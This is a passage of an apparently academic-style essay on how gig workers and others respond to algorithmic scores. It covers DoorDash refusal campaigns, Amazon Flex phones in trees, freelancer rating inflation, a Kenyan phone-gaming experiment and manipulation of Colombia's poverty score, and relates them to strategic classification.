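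The requirement varies by city. DoorDash's *New York City Dasher Rewards Program* sets it at 65% for Silver and 85% for Gold and Platinum. Elsewhere DoorDash has moved towards a combined score. In the pilot, which it described in *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible* (2024), acceptance counted for 25 points out of 100 and Platinum required 75. A courier who refused nearly every order could therefore reach Platinum only with an almost perfect record on the other three measures. The current version also counts orders completed in the last 30 days, which tend to be fewer for couriers who refuse a lot.

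These scores matter to #DeclineNow members because couriers with a rewards status get priority for the orders that selective couriers wait for, the ones that pay the most in the area, counting tips. Gold and Platinum couriers, who refuse the fewest jobs, can also block offers from one or three shops for two weeks, and in New York this doesn't lower their acceptance rate.

Other penalties are more direct. Couriers who choose hourly pay can decline one offer an hour, and under the rules in DoorDash's *Earn by Time mode*, a second refusal within the hour ends the hourly arrangement. Doug H, in *DoorDash can pause or end your Dash for low acceptance rates*, an article last updated in June 2026, reports that DoorDash pauses couriers paid per delivery for five minutes after they decline too many offers in a row, and may end their session after three pauses. Couriers whose session ends lose the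 hours they had booked and can start again only if the area is busy. DoorDash doesn't do this in every city. It tells couriers that the pause lets others see the refused orders first.

### A model of refusal

Sigg and colleagues built a simple model to find out who gains from a campaign like this. One order arrives every minute, and the platform offers it to a random idle courier for $4. Members of the campaign refuse anything below $7, and everyone else accepts at any price. After each refusal, the platform adds 25 cents and offers the order again to a random idle courier, possibly the one who just refused it. A courier who accepts is busy for 30 minutes.

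An order has to go from $4 to $7 in steps of 25 cents, so members must refuse it 12 times before one of them will take it. All 12 of those offers have to reach members, and so does the thirteenth, which a member accepts. If q is the share of idle couriers who belong to the campaign, the chance of this is

q¹³.

The chance is tiny unless nearly every idle courier has joined the campaign. A courier outside the campaign who gets the order first still benefits from the earlier refusals.

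| Members among idle couriers | Chance that a member gets the order, at $7 | Average pay if a non-member gets it | Average pay for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | $4.25 | $4.25 |
| 80% | 5% | $4.81 | $4.93 |
| 90% | 25% | $5.14 | $5.61 |
| 99% | 88% | $5.46 | $6.81 |

Members usually make up a larger share of idle couriers than of the workforce, because non-members accept the first offer they get, while members refuse offers and keep waiting.

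The model also assumes that couriers travel six miles per order at 60 cents a mile, a cost of $3.60. A $4 order therefore earns a courier 40 cents and a $7 order earns $3.40, eight and a half times as much. These inputs are reasonable guesses based on the US tax authority's mileage rate, couriers' forums and some 200 pay records that the campaign group Working Washington collected. Sigg and colleagues found no documents on how many orders compete for the same couriers, so they estimated the rate themselves, at one a minute.

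They prove that a campaign of any size raises the workforce's average income, since an order still gets delivered whenever a courier is free, and never for less than before. If only a few couriers join, the gain is small, and most of it may go to those who didn't join.

### Scarce couriers and spare ones

Whether it pays to join the campaign depends on how many couriers are waiting for work. With one order a minute and 30 minutes per delivery, 30 couriers can stay busy. If there are 30 or fewer, labour is scarce, and everyone delivers two orders an hour whether or not they refuse low offers. Non-members make 80 cents an hour after costs and members make $6.80, so joining adds $6 an hour, and non-members get no benefit from the campaign.

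When labour is scarce, a courier could gain the same $6 by declining alone, without #DeclineNow. At most one courier is idle at any moment, so the platform offers the same order to that courier 13 times, raising the price until the courier accepts.

With more than 30 couriers, some are always waiting, and a non-member can take an order after a few refusals. Non-members can therefore free-ride, which means benefiting from a joint effort without taking part in it. Suppose there are 60 couriers and half of them join. Without a campaign, each would deliver one order an hour and keep 40 cents. With it, members in the model make roughly $1 an hour and non-members more than $2. Everyone is better off than without the campaign, but each member would make more by leaving it while the others kept refusing.

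The campaign can still work with a small surplus of couriers. If there are 36, half of them members, the 18 non-members can deliver at most 36 of the 60 orders that arrive each hour. That leaves at least 24 for the members, who make $4.53 an hour or more, while the non-members make less than $3. But once there are enough non-members to deliver every order, the members have no guaranteed work. This happens when there are twice as many couriers as the orders require if half of them stay outside the campaign, or ten times as many if only a tenth do.

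Gig platforms often have a large surplus of workers. Sigg and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing in a big Asian city that found 200 to 650 drivers for fewer than 75 jobs. If delivery markets are similar, nearly all couriers must join a campaign before joining benefits them. Dubal noted in 2021 that DoorDash kept recruiting couriers with bonuses. She compared these new couriers, who hadn't heard of the campaign, to strike-breakers.

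Sigg and colleagues suggest that members could reduce the surplus by working in shifts. Suppose 80 of 100 couriers are members. If they all work at the same time, the 20 non-members can take up to 40 of the 60 orders an hour. Each member can count on only a quarter of an order an hour, worth 85 cents. If the members divide into four shifts, 20 members and 20 non-members are working at any time. The non-members can still take 40 orders, but the remaining 20 now go to 20 members, who each make at least $3.40 per hour on shift.

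Shifts cut the members' share of the couriers on the road from 80% to 50%, so non-members get more chances to accept an order early. In the simulations, dividing into shifts works best for large campaigns. It would also require much more organisation than a shared rule for accepting or declining orders. In the model, orders arrive steadily, whereas real customers mostly want lunch and dinner. Four six-hour shifts would leave some members working through the small hours, and they would want something in return.

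### Where real platforms differ

The $6 advantage depends on the platform offering a refused order to the same courier again. Farrar's experience suggests that Deliveroo does this at least sometimes. DoorDash's five-minute pause makes a repeat offer less likely, because it removes a courier who keeps refusing from the queue so that others can see the order. Twelve refusals in a row could easily trigger the pause.

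The campaign would also be weaker when there are spare couriers if orders never returned to someone who had refused them. With 30 idle couriers, 27 of them members, a member gets the order 25% of the time if it can return, but 17% if it can't. The problem is worse in small areas. Sigg and colleagues tested a version in which the platform considers only ten couriers for each order, and found that members did slightly better than in the main model, because some groups of ten contain only members. If 90% of idle couriers are members, about 35% of groups are like this. But this version still lets orders return. If it didn't, ten refusals in an all-member group would bring the price to $6.50, and the order would go undelivered because there would be nobody left to ask.

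The model also assumes that customers never cancel, however long couriers keep refusing an order. Cancellations clearly happen, since DoorDash has rules for paying couriers when customers or restaurants cancel, and the company told Bloomberg that coordinated refusals slow deliveries down. But this may not matter much to the couriers. If everyone joined, each order would bring in $3.40 after costs instead of 40 cents, so couriers would still earn more even if up to 88% of orders disappeared. With running costs of $2 per order, that limit falls to 60%. Twelve quick refusals take perhaps a minute or two, which probably won't make that many customers cancel. A lasting rise in pay could lose more orders if DoorDash passed it on to customers as higher fees, which the model leaves out.

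A more serious omission is the penalty for declining orders. In the model, every idle courier has the same chance of getting an order. DoorDash gives priority to high-status couriers, and acceptance rates help to determine status. A low-paying order is therefore more likely to go straight to someone who will accept it, before anyone can push up the price by declining. Members also lose priority for the good orders. When labour is scarce, joining is a mistake only if this loss exceeds $6 an hour. When there are many spare couriers, joining may be a mistake even without it.

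DoorDash can respond in other ways that the model doesn't allow. In the model, the platform follows one fixed rule, starts every order at $4 and sells each one separately. If DoorDash started at $2 instead, members would have to refuse 20 times, and with 90% of idle couriers in the campaign, their chance of getting the order would fall from 25% to 11%. Vigil also describes DoorDash bundling an order that has no tip with one that pays decently, so a courier who refuses the bad order also loses the good one.

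Most of these objections don't undermine the claim that refusals raise total pay, at least while the platform keeps its prices and rules the same. The claim that an individual courier gains by joining in is much weaker, especially in crowded markets, where couriers have the most reason to want higher pay.

### Phones in trees and false orders

A courier who declines a job truthfully signals to the platform that they won't do it at that price. Some workers have also sent false signals to dispatch software.

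In 2020, phones appeared in trees outside delivery stations and Whole Foods shops in the Chicago suburbs. Amazon, which owns Whole Foods, has an app called Flex that lets people deliver orders in their own cars. For its fastest jobs, called Instant Offers, the app used phone locations to find drivers near the pick-up point. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (2020), the app could locate a phone to within about 20 feet. A phone outside the shop door would get an offer before a driver in a car a block away. Participating drivers connected their own phones to the ones in the trees and waited nearby.

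Other drivers believed that somebody was running this as a business and charging for access. Roberts (2020), in *The bizarre reason Amazon drivers are hanging phones in trees*, reported that the organiser probably kept $8 of the $18 an hour that Amazon paid. In the original report, by contrast, a person who meets Amazon's requirements accepts a route at $18 an hour and pays someone else $10 to drive it, perhaps someone without a licence or a work permit. Both accounts rest on an anonymous source. If either is right, some drivers got little more than half of what Amazon paid for their work.

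The scheme seems to have ended within days of the first report. In Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted*, drivers in several cities said they were suddenly getting offers miles from a shop, after weeks with hardly any. The phones near one Chicago shop were gone. Amazon wouldn't say whether it had changed anything, but a person who knew the system said a few lines of code would be enough to limit offers to drivers outside the area right around each shop.

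A driver in Tennessee who lived next door to a Whole Foods used to receive offers every morning but stopped getting any, as one would expect if Amazon had excluded the nearest area. Publicity alone might have persuaded the organisers to take the phones down, but it wouldn't explain why this driver's offers stopped. Excluding the nearest area would hurt Amazon as well as nearby drivers, because drivers who start further away take longer to deliver, and speed had been Amazon's first priority when it designed the system.

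The drivers' accounts also suggest that the scheme took work from other drivers. The number of Instant Offers depends on how much customers order, so every extra job for a driver with a phone in a tree was one fewer for somebody else. The phones did not raise the pay for a delivery. If every driver had hung one up, they would all have appeared equally close to the door again, and each would have had to buy a second phone. Some Flex drivers used apps that automatically grabbed scheduled routes as soon as they appeared, which also left less work for everybody else.

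In the refusal model, by contrast, couriers outside the campaign never earn less because of it, and the extra money comes from the platform. Real refusals can hurt other couriers somewhat, because selective couriers leave the worst-paid orders to newcomers who don't know to decline them. Even so, #DeclineNow was trying to raise what the job paid and needed other couriers to copy it, whereas putting phones in trees depended on other drivers not doing the same.

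Drivers for ride-hailing apps in Indonesia have used software that reports a false location. A driver who appears to be outside a busy station moves ahead of those who are actually there, and the passenger waits longer. DoorDash's policy protects couriers' right to decline jobs, but lists faking a location and opening several accounts among the reasons for removing a courier.

Artificial orders, by contrast, can bring in money without taking a job from anyone. Some couriers in China have worked with restaurants to place orders nobody wanted so they could qualify for bonus pay, according to studies that Sigg and colleagues list. Suppose a courier gets a $20 bonus for 30 deliveries and has made 28. If each false order costs $5 in fees, two of them cost $10 and bring in $20. The platform pays for this at first. If the company then sees how many people reach 30 and raises the target, other couriers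 may find the bonus harder to earn. The false orders also enter the platform's records as real demand, so software that learned from those records could send couriers to wait outside a restaurant with hardly any customers.

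## Ratings that rise because people adapt to them

Drivers can log off or decline jobs on their own, but customers set their ratings. A worker who wants a higher rating has to change what customers report, by doing better work or in some other way. Customers also adapt by giving higher scores once they know how much a low one hurts the worker, so ratings can rise even when the work stays the same.

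### Gaming and improvement

Gaming means raising a score without raising the quality it stands for, while improvement means raising both. If one driver keeps bottles of water for passengers and another asks for five stars at the end of each trip, either driver could be gaming or improving, although the water looks like improvement and the request looks like gaming.

Offering passengers water makes the trip a little more pleasant, so a driver who does it has improved if the platform uses ratings to find drivers whom passengers like. Offering water is gaming if the platform uses ratings to find safe drivers, because a grateful passenger may forgive some hard braking. Whether asking for five stars is gaming depends on the passenger. Some passengers think four stars is a good mark and don't know that a driver with that average could lose access to the app. If they enjoyed the trip, the request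 makes their rating more accurate. It makes the rating less accurate when a passenger disliked the trip and gives five stars to avoid an awkward moment, but the platform records the same five stars in both cases.

Discounts are another borderline case. *Harvesting Ratings*, which models competition between an established seller and a newcomer, starts from evidence that customers rate value for money, so sellers can raise their ratings by cutting prices. Customers who pay the low price get a better deal, but later customers who see the high rating may have to pay the full price.

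### What freelancers do about their scores

For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman spent more than three years studying freelancers on a labour platform that scored them with an undisclosed formula. Some experimented to find out what would raise their score, while others limited their activity on the platform. Their reactions depended on how well they were doing, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already dropped. Rahman calls this an "invisible cage" because workers can't predict what the platform will reward or when that will change.

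In *Algorithms and their Affordances*, Bellesia, Mattarelli and Bertolotti (2023) interviewed 66 freelancers on a large platform, which they refer to by a pseudonym. The platform tells freelancers part of the formula for their score. The formula includes clients' public star ratings and a private rating that the freelancer never sees. Contracts left open for a long time and several jobs without feedback lower the score, but the platform doesn't say by how much.

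New freelancers have no visible score until they have six completed and reviewed jobs, so many of them start by working for very little. A translator told the researchers, "I was more or less giving away work for free". Software developers took on transcription and translation because small, easy jobs earn reviews quickly. Some clients asked for a lower price in exchange for a good review.

Freelancers with an established score have other methods. Many remind clients to leave feedback. One designer's score fell from 96 to 94 because a client had stopped replying and left a contract open, so the designer closed it. Closing the contract counts as gaming under the definition above, since the work was no better, but it probably made the score more accurate. Another designer noticed that unrated jobs didn't count towards the average and, when a job had gone badly, asked the client not to leave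 feedback. Several unrated jobs lower the score, so this can work only occasionally. A third designer never asked for a good review, believing that the process should be honest.

Of the 66 freelancers, 50 had scores above 90%, so the interviews mostly describe people who did well and reveal less about those who tried the same methods and gave up.

Sutherland, Jarrahi and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 freelancers and 19 clients on Upwork, a large freelancing site, for *Work Precarity and Gig Literacies in Online Freelancing*. One freelancer gave clients refunds to dissuade them from leaving bad reviews. A client who had received unusable work let the freelancer choose between a bad rating and cancelling the contract without pay. The freelancer chose to cancel, so the failed job left no bad rating.

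Others broke projects into smaller jobs to collect more good ratings, so that a later bad one would matter less. For example, if every job counts equally, a freelancer with nine good ratings and one bad one has 90% good ratings. Splitting each of the nine good projects in two would give them 18 good ratings out of 19, or about 95%. One worker recorded four hours of work as one to make their hourly rate look higher to future clients.

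Another freelancer never recovered on Upwork from an early bad rating, but kept working outside the platform for clients they had met there. Upwork's records would show a poorly rated freelancer who stopped getting work, even though clients were satisfied enough to keep hiring them. A model trained on those records would learn too little about workers who recover from a bad start.

### Deals between two people

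There is less evidence of coordination here than for surge pricing. Each of these deals involves one freelancer and one client, and freelancers on forums mostly share advice about how the score works. Groups that trade ratings may well exist, but no case is as well documented as the log-offs at Reagan National.

The best figure on pressure to inflate ratings comes from *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), a study of a large, unnamed freelancing marketplace. The paper cites a survey in which 20% of employers on the site said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive public rating. It also notes that workers and employers can arrange ratings by private email, which makes these arrangements hard to count.

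The marketplace's rules also make it expensive to trade ratings. According to a later version of the study, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020), only an employer who has completed a contract with a worker can rate them, and contracts worth more money count for more, so a friend who wanted to help would have to pay for a sizeable job. Splitting a project doesn't raise the weighted average either, if each part gets the same rating. Reviews are easier to fake on sites where anyone can post one. Filippas and colleagues cite research on restaurants that faked Yelp reviews to promote themselves and harm competitors.

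Workers also need less coordination to influence their ratings than to influence surge prices. One driver out of 150 can barely change the surge by logging off, but a freelancer who gives a refund to avoid a bad review protects their own score regardless of what others do.

### Five marketplaces where ratings went up

On the freelancing site, the average public rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect rating went from 33% to 85%. Filippas and colleagues also found that ratings rose on a rival freelancing site, a home-rental site, a site for renting durable goods, and a service that sends customers a nearby provider.

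Ratings may have risen because customers became more satisfied or because they lowered their standards. Filippas and colleagues call the second possibility "reputation inflation." To tell the two apart, they needed a measure of satisfaction that raters had less reason to inflate.

The site began asking employers for a private rating, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15% gave a clearly bad answer in private, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% gave at least four stars publicly. From June 2014 to early 2015, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly.

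The private ratings cover too short a period to explain the whole rise, so the researchers also used written comments. They trained a model on 1,492 early comments to predict star ratings from the words, then used it to estimate how many stars early employers would have given with the later comments. Actual ratings rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, while predicted ratings rose by only 0.29, to 4.25. On this estimate, greater satisfaction explains 32% of the rise and lower standards explain the other 68%. With a model trained on 10,555 comments from 2008, the shares are 43% and 57%.

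In a simpler comparison that uses no model, employers who described the work as "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The exact shares are uncertain. The 2017 version attributed 36% or 48% of the rise to lower standards, depending on which comments the researchers used for training. A comparison of nearly identical sentences from 2008 and 2015 gave about 30% for those years. The abstract of the version published in 2022 says only that "much of" the increase is inflation. Filippas went further in a press release, INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), saying of the increase that "it's not because people are more satisfied with what they receive". Yet even the 48% estimate leaves about half of the rise to greater satisfaction.

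Filippas and colleagues regard their estimates of rating inflation as lower bounds, because written praise can inflate too. An employer who once wrote "good" may now write "great" about the same work, and the model would count this as greater satisfaction. But the estimates could also be too high, because comments are an imperfect guide to satisfaction, and a model trained on imperfect signals makes predictions that stay close to the average. If the words captured only half of the differences in satisfaction, a real improvement worth 0.4 stars could appear as 0.2, and the method would count the other 0.2 as inflation.

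The private ratings don't have this problem, since they fell while the public ones rose. They are better evidence that standards dropped, at least in those months, but they can't show how much of the nine-year rise was inflation. A change in who used the site probably doesn't explain the rise, because Filippas and colleagues found similar increases for first-time employers, first-time workers, cheap jobs and expensive ones.

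### When private scores became public

In March 2015 the site began showing a new score on workers' profiles, calculated from the private ratings. It updated each score only after five new ratings, so that workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which rating. If employers had been generous in public only because they feared an angry response from the worker, this change should have made little difference.

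Instead, the ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the gap between the actual score and the one predicted from the comments jumped by 0.07 points on a ten-point scale, then grew by about 0.011 points a month. The change was small because most private ratings were already high. A 2019 draft of the study projected that the average would reach the maximum in about seven years if the trend continued. That is probably too fast, since the site's public ratings rose by about half a star in 2007 but then took more than eight years to rise by roughly as much again.

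Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers don't want to harm a worker's prospects, even anonymously. They also mention that workers may have started telling employers how much the private score mattered, or offering to put things right in return for a better one. In both explanations, employers changed their ratings because the ratings had consequences for the worker.

The March 2015 change matters for performative prediction because the site kept asking employers the same question and changed only what it did with the answers, and the answers changed. Strategic classification usually lets only the features change. Here freelancers do change features, such as their prices and choice of jobs, but employers also change the stars, which are the outcome a model would learn to predict. The effect of the change in stars can be seen in the model trained on early comments, which by 2016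 was predicting 4.25 stars for comments that came with an average of 4.86.

Public ratings also kept rising for years under broadly the same star system. The data therefore depended on the system's design and on how long people had been using it, but a distribution map doesn't account for length of use.

### What a five-star rating still reveals

Filippas and colleagues explain rating inflation with a model in which employers are either satisfied or dissatisfied and can give a good or a bad rating. Satisfied employers always give a good rating. Dissatisfied employers get some benefit from telling the truth, but they also bear part of the harm a bad rating does to the worker, either as guilt or as trouble from the worker. If their share of the harm outweighs the benefit, they give a good rating too.

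Suppose that half of all workers are good and satisfy 90% of employers, while the rest are bad and satisfy 50%. If every employer rates honestly, good workers get 90 five-star ratings per 100 jobs and bad workers get 50. A five-star rating then means a 90 in 140 chance, or 64%, that the worker is good. Now suppose that only one in ten dissatisfied employers rates honestly and the rest give five stars. Good workers get 99 five-star ratings and bad workers get 95, so the chance falls to 99 in 194, or 51%, barely above the 50% an employer would assume without any rating.

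| | All dissatisfied employers honest | One in ten honest |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs by good workers that get five stars | 90% | 99% |
| Jobs by bad workers that get five stars | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that a worker with five stars is good | 64% | 51% |
| Chance that a worker with a lower rating is good | 17% | 17% |
| Jobs that get a lower rating | 30% | 3% |
| Pay lost after a lower rating | $19 | $14 |

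A lower rating is as informative as before, because only dissatisfied employers give one and their leniency benefits good and bad workers equally. But employers now give lower ratings in 3% of jobs instead of 30%, so this information is rarely available to other employers.

The last row assumes that a satisfactory job is worth $100 and that employers pay what they expect the next job to be worth. When ratings are honest, a worker earns about $76 after a five-star rating and $57 after a lower one. When ratings are inflated, a worker earns only about $70 after a five-star rating and still earns $57 after a lower one, so the penalty for a lower rating shrinks from about $19 to about $13.

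This conflicts with the explanation in the introduction to *Reputation Inflation* that a given bad score hurts workers more as ratings inflate, so employers become even less willing to give it. In the model, inflation makes it slightly easier for employers to be honest, so the model can explain why ratings are too high but not why inflation would keep feeding itself. Inflation may still do so in practice. Four stars was above the site's average in early 2007 and far below it by 2016, so the same rating could have turned from praise into a warning. The model can't include that change because it has only two ratings.

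Employers can recover some of the lost information by looking at more ratings. In the example, ten honestly rated jobs would give a good worker one low rating on average and a bad worker five. With inflation, it takes a hundred jobs to produce the same number of low ratings for each. Inflation matters less for Uber drivers, whose rating is an average of up to 500 trips. If every lower rating were one star, good drivers would average 4.96 and bad ones 4.80, and a cut-off of 4.85, like the one in Uber's Advantage Mode, would still separate most of them. But a freelancer may have only six reviews. A bad freelancer has a 2% chance of six perfect ratings if all employers rate honestly, and a 74% chance if only one in ten dissatisfied employers does.

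Filippas and colleagues also measured the loss of information on the real site by calculating how much of the variation in ratings differences between workers explained. That share fell from 68% in 2007 to 30% in 2016. The calculation assumes that workers' abilities varied as much in 2016 as in 2007. If many of the worst workers had left the site, the share would have fallen even if raters' standards had stayed the same.

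Platforms have no easy remedy. Adding a sixth star would help only until raters got used to it. In the US Army, senior officers can give a "most qualified" rating to no more than half of the officers they assess, but a client who hires one freelancer has nobody to rank them against. Airbnb began hiding each side's rating until both had submitted theirs, which prevents direct retaliation, but this reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%, according to research that Filippas and colleagues cite.

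Some clients told Sutherland and colleagues that Upwork's scores were inflated, so they set small tests or looked at how clearly freelancers described themselves. In one test, freelancers had to include an arbitrary word from the job description in their application to prove that they had read it. Another client gave up to four people the same hour-long task and hired the best one or two.

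## Whether individuals respond as strategic classification assumes

Freelancers who test what raises a hidden score are guessing at the rule, and so are couriers who know which factors count but not how much. Strategic classification assumes instead that people know the rule exactly, make the change that benefits them most, face costs of a known form, decide independently, and act only after the rule is fixed. Some of the best evidence on these assumptions comes from outside gig work, from a phone experiment in Kenya and a poverty score in Colombia.

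### An app that paid people to look rich

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi for *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. Each installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. The app imitated digital credit, in which lenders use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid people directly.

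Participants received a new "challenge" every Wednesday. In control weeks the app paid everyone the same regardless of behaviour, which showed how people naturally used their phones. In other weeks it paid for a single behaviour at a random rate, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Some rates were negative, so people earned more by doing less. Because the rates were random, people on high and low rates were otherwise similar, so differences in their behaviour could be attributed to the money.

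In the last stage, the app paid users according to a prediction about them. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that the user was a high earner. Some participants saw only the message. Others also saw how much each behaviour would earn them and had a calculator to try out combinations.

The researchers' model gives each person a natural level of a behaviour, x₀, and lets them choose another level, x. If the app pays β for each unit, the person maximises

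βx − ½c(x − x₀)².

The second term is the cost of departing from normal habits, and c measures how steep it is. Because the cost is quadratic, the tenth extra call is harder to make than the first. One more unit brings in β and costs c(x − x₀), so the person stops where the two are equal:

x = x₀ + β/c.

Doubling the pay therefore doubles the change in behaviour. The full model covers many behaviours and lets c differ between people. The researchers could estimate c by comparing behaviour at different randomly assigned pay rates.

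| Behaviour | Estimated c (cents per unit squared) | Extra units a week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Evening text, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different person who texts the user | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People could change their texting easily and their calling less easily, but they could hardly change the average length of their calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were also harder to change than simple counts.

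The quadratic form fit fairly well, since behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the pay. But people responded less to negative rates than to positive ones, whereas the formula assumes that sending ten fewer texts is exactly as hard as sending ten more. People may be reluctant to give up messages they need to send. The model could therefore overstate how far people will cut back on something that lowers their score.

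Guessing the costs would be cheaper than measuring them. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and US online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30, and respondents generally overestimated how easy phone habits were to change. Even so, in simulations a rule based on these guesses did much better than a standard one for one of the two traits tested and about as well for the other, so a designer may not need to know the costs very precisely.

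### What it cost to disclose the rule

The researchers compared two rules for setting the pay rates. The standard rule best fit behaviour in the control weeks. To predict income, it added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The strategy-robust rule best fit the behaviour that the cost model predicted once people knew the rates. It cut the penalty for a sent text to 0.107 cents, dropped the payment for received texts, and added a small penalty for evening texts, which are harder to change. By the formula above, the standard rule's penalty would make a typical person send about 11 fewer texts a week, and the robust rule's about three fewer.

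The measure of success was the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, given their real income or other trait. These figures are averages over all the traits in the experiment.

| Typical error | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's forecast for a disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual result, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
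| Actual result, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the robust version instead would give an error 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the robust method cuts the increase in error from disclosure by 59%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 22% to 96%. The 9.3% also includes a small benefit from switching rules. Disclosure raised the robust rule's own error by about 11%.

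These figures have changed between versions of the study. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reported 23% for the standard rule and about 8% for the robust one, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reported 17% and 6%. The robust rule performed better in both, so the ranking is more reliable than any one percentage.

For income alone, the robust rule's advantage after disclosure was small enough to be due to chance. Phone use was a poor guide to income. It explained less than 3% of the differences in income between people, so at best it made the payments about 1% more accurate than paying everyone the same. Disclosing the standard income rule raised its error by around 3.5%. That estimate is imprecise, but if it is right, disclosure reduced accuracy by more than the phone data had improved it.

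Participants were also openly invited to game the score. The message described what sort of person to imitate, and nobody risked a penalty for doing so. By contrast, a courier who fakes a location can lose access to the app, and a loan applicant may never wonder whether their texts count. The analysis left out people who didn't accept a week's challenge or upload their data, and they were probably the least interested in gaming the score. These conditions would all make the response in Nairobi stronger than usual. But the average payout was about $4 a week, and a driver whose whole income depends on a score has far more reason to study it. The 23% is therefore a poor guide to what a gig platform would lose by publishing its formula.

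### Knowing the rule and making the best of it

Among participants who saw the pay rates, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour across all the prediction challenges went in the direction the rule rewarded, though only 17% were both in that direction and statistically significant. Among people who saw only the goal, 61% of the changes went in the wrong direction. Those trying to pass for high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, while the standard rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts, although the estimates are too noisy to rule out chance. The mistake was reasonable, because few people would guess that sending fewer texts makes someone look like a high earner.

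Secrecy worked over a single week. When the standard rule was kept secret, its error was only about 3% higher than in the control weeks. But someone with more time can learn more about a secret rule. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a digital lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out the formula, and took $30,000 in a day.

Even people who knew the rule gamed it less effectively than the model predicted. Disclosure was predicted to more than double the standard rule's error, from $3.66 to $7.78. The error actually rose from $3.78 to $4.64, about a fifth of the predicted increase. People clearly did less gaming than predicted, but not necessarily a fifth as much, because error doesn't rise in proportion to effort. The model was better at ranking rules than at predicting how badly the most gameable ones would perform.

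It ranked them well mainly because it allowed for differences between people. If every participant made ten extra calls, the app could subtract ten from everyone's total and its predictions would be as good as before. If some people make 20 extra calls and others make none, the app can no longer distinguish high earners from people who are good at gaming it. In the experiment, people at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. Technical skill explained little of this difference, since those who reported advanced skills found it only 9% easier on average.

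When the researchers removed the unexplained differences between people from the model, it predicted the disclosed rules' errors no better than assuming that nobody would react. This is a problem for the original version of strategic classification, which gives everybody the same costs. It describes the average response but leaves out the variation, which caused most of the rules' errors in Nairobi.

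### Colombia's cliff at 47

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0, the poorest, to 100, based on factors such as housing, schooling and income. In towns and cities, a score of 47 or less qualified a family for subsidised health insurance. Municipal staff interviewed families at home and entered their answers into a program that calculated the score. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

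At first local officials didn't know the formula, and many people wrongly thought that an interview was enough to qualify. The number of interviews rose sharply before local elections, as politicians provided what voters thought they needed.

Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 the data began to show many more families just below the cut-off than just above it, and this gap grew over the next five years. Household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained from a low score, show no such gap. Strategic classification predicts this kind of gap at a threshold once people know the rule.

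But the families probably didn't cause most of it. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were almost identical to those of another family interviewed in the same town and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with half of the people in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their records listed the same supervisor, data-entry clerk, and answers about schooling, earnings and possessions.

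The recorded scores usually matched the recorded answers, so the cheats had mostly changed the answers and let the program calculate the scores. The cliff was larger in places with close mayoral elections, but only in interviews from the six months before the vote. Some families also reportedly hid possessions or borrowed other people's children. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that officials and others altered the scores of about three million people, which cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

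The score of 31 is also hard to explain with the usual cost function, which assumes that a bigger change takes more effort. Someone who had to work for every point would have stopped at 47, but an official who copies one set of answers 45,000 times does no extra work to go 16 points further than necessary.

In 2003 the government brought in a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret. Yet when Colombia's council for economic and social policy (CONPES) proposed a fourth version of the system in its *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), it still listed manipulated information among the problems with the third. Keeping the formula secret does little good if people can guess which answers make them look poorer, and any family can guess that owning less will. The council proposed checking answers against other government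 records and closing gaps in the law on punishing fraud. Both measures make cheating harder or riskier, even for people who know the formula.

Some signals on gig platforms are easier for workers to interpret than others. A courier can tell without seeing the formula that cancelling orders hurts their score, but would find it much harder to guess how a dispatch system weighs past deliveries against distance.

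### Acting alone and moving second

The coordinated log-offs at Reagan National violated the assumption that people act separately. So did the case in Colombia, where one office changed the features of thousands of people. Even in Kenya, where the app paid each participant separately, some of the behaviours involved other people. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent about four extra texts for each cent offered. The researchers suggest that participants were asking friends to call. They may be right, but they tested many such side effects and only about 5% were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce.

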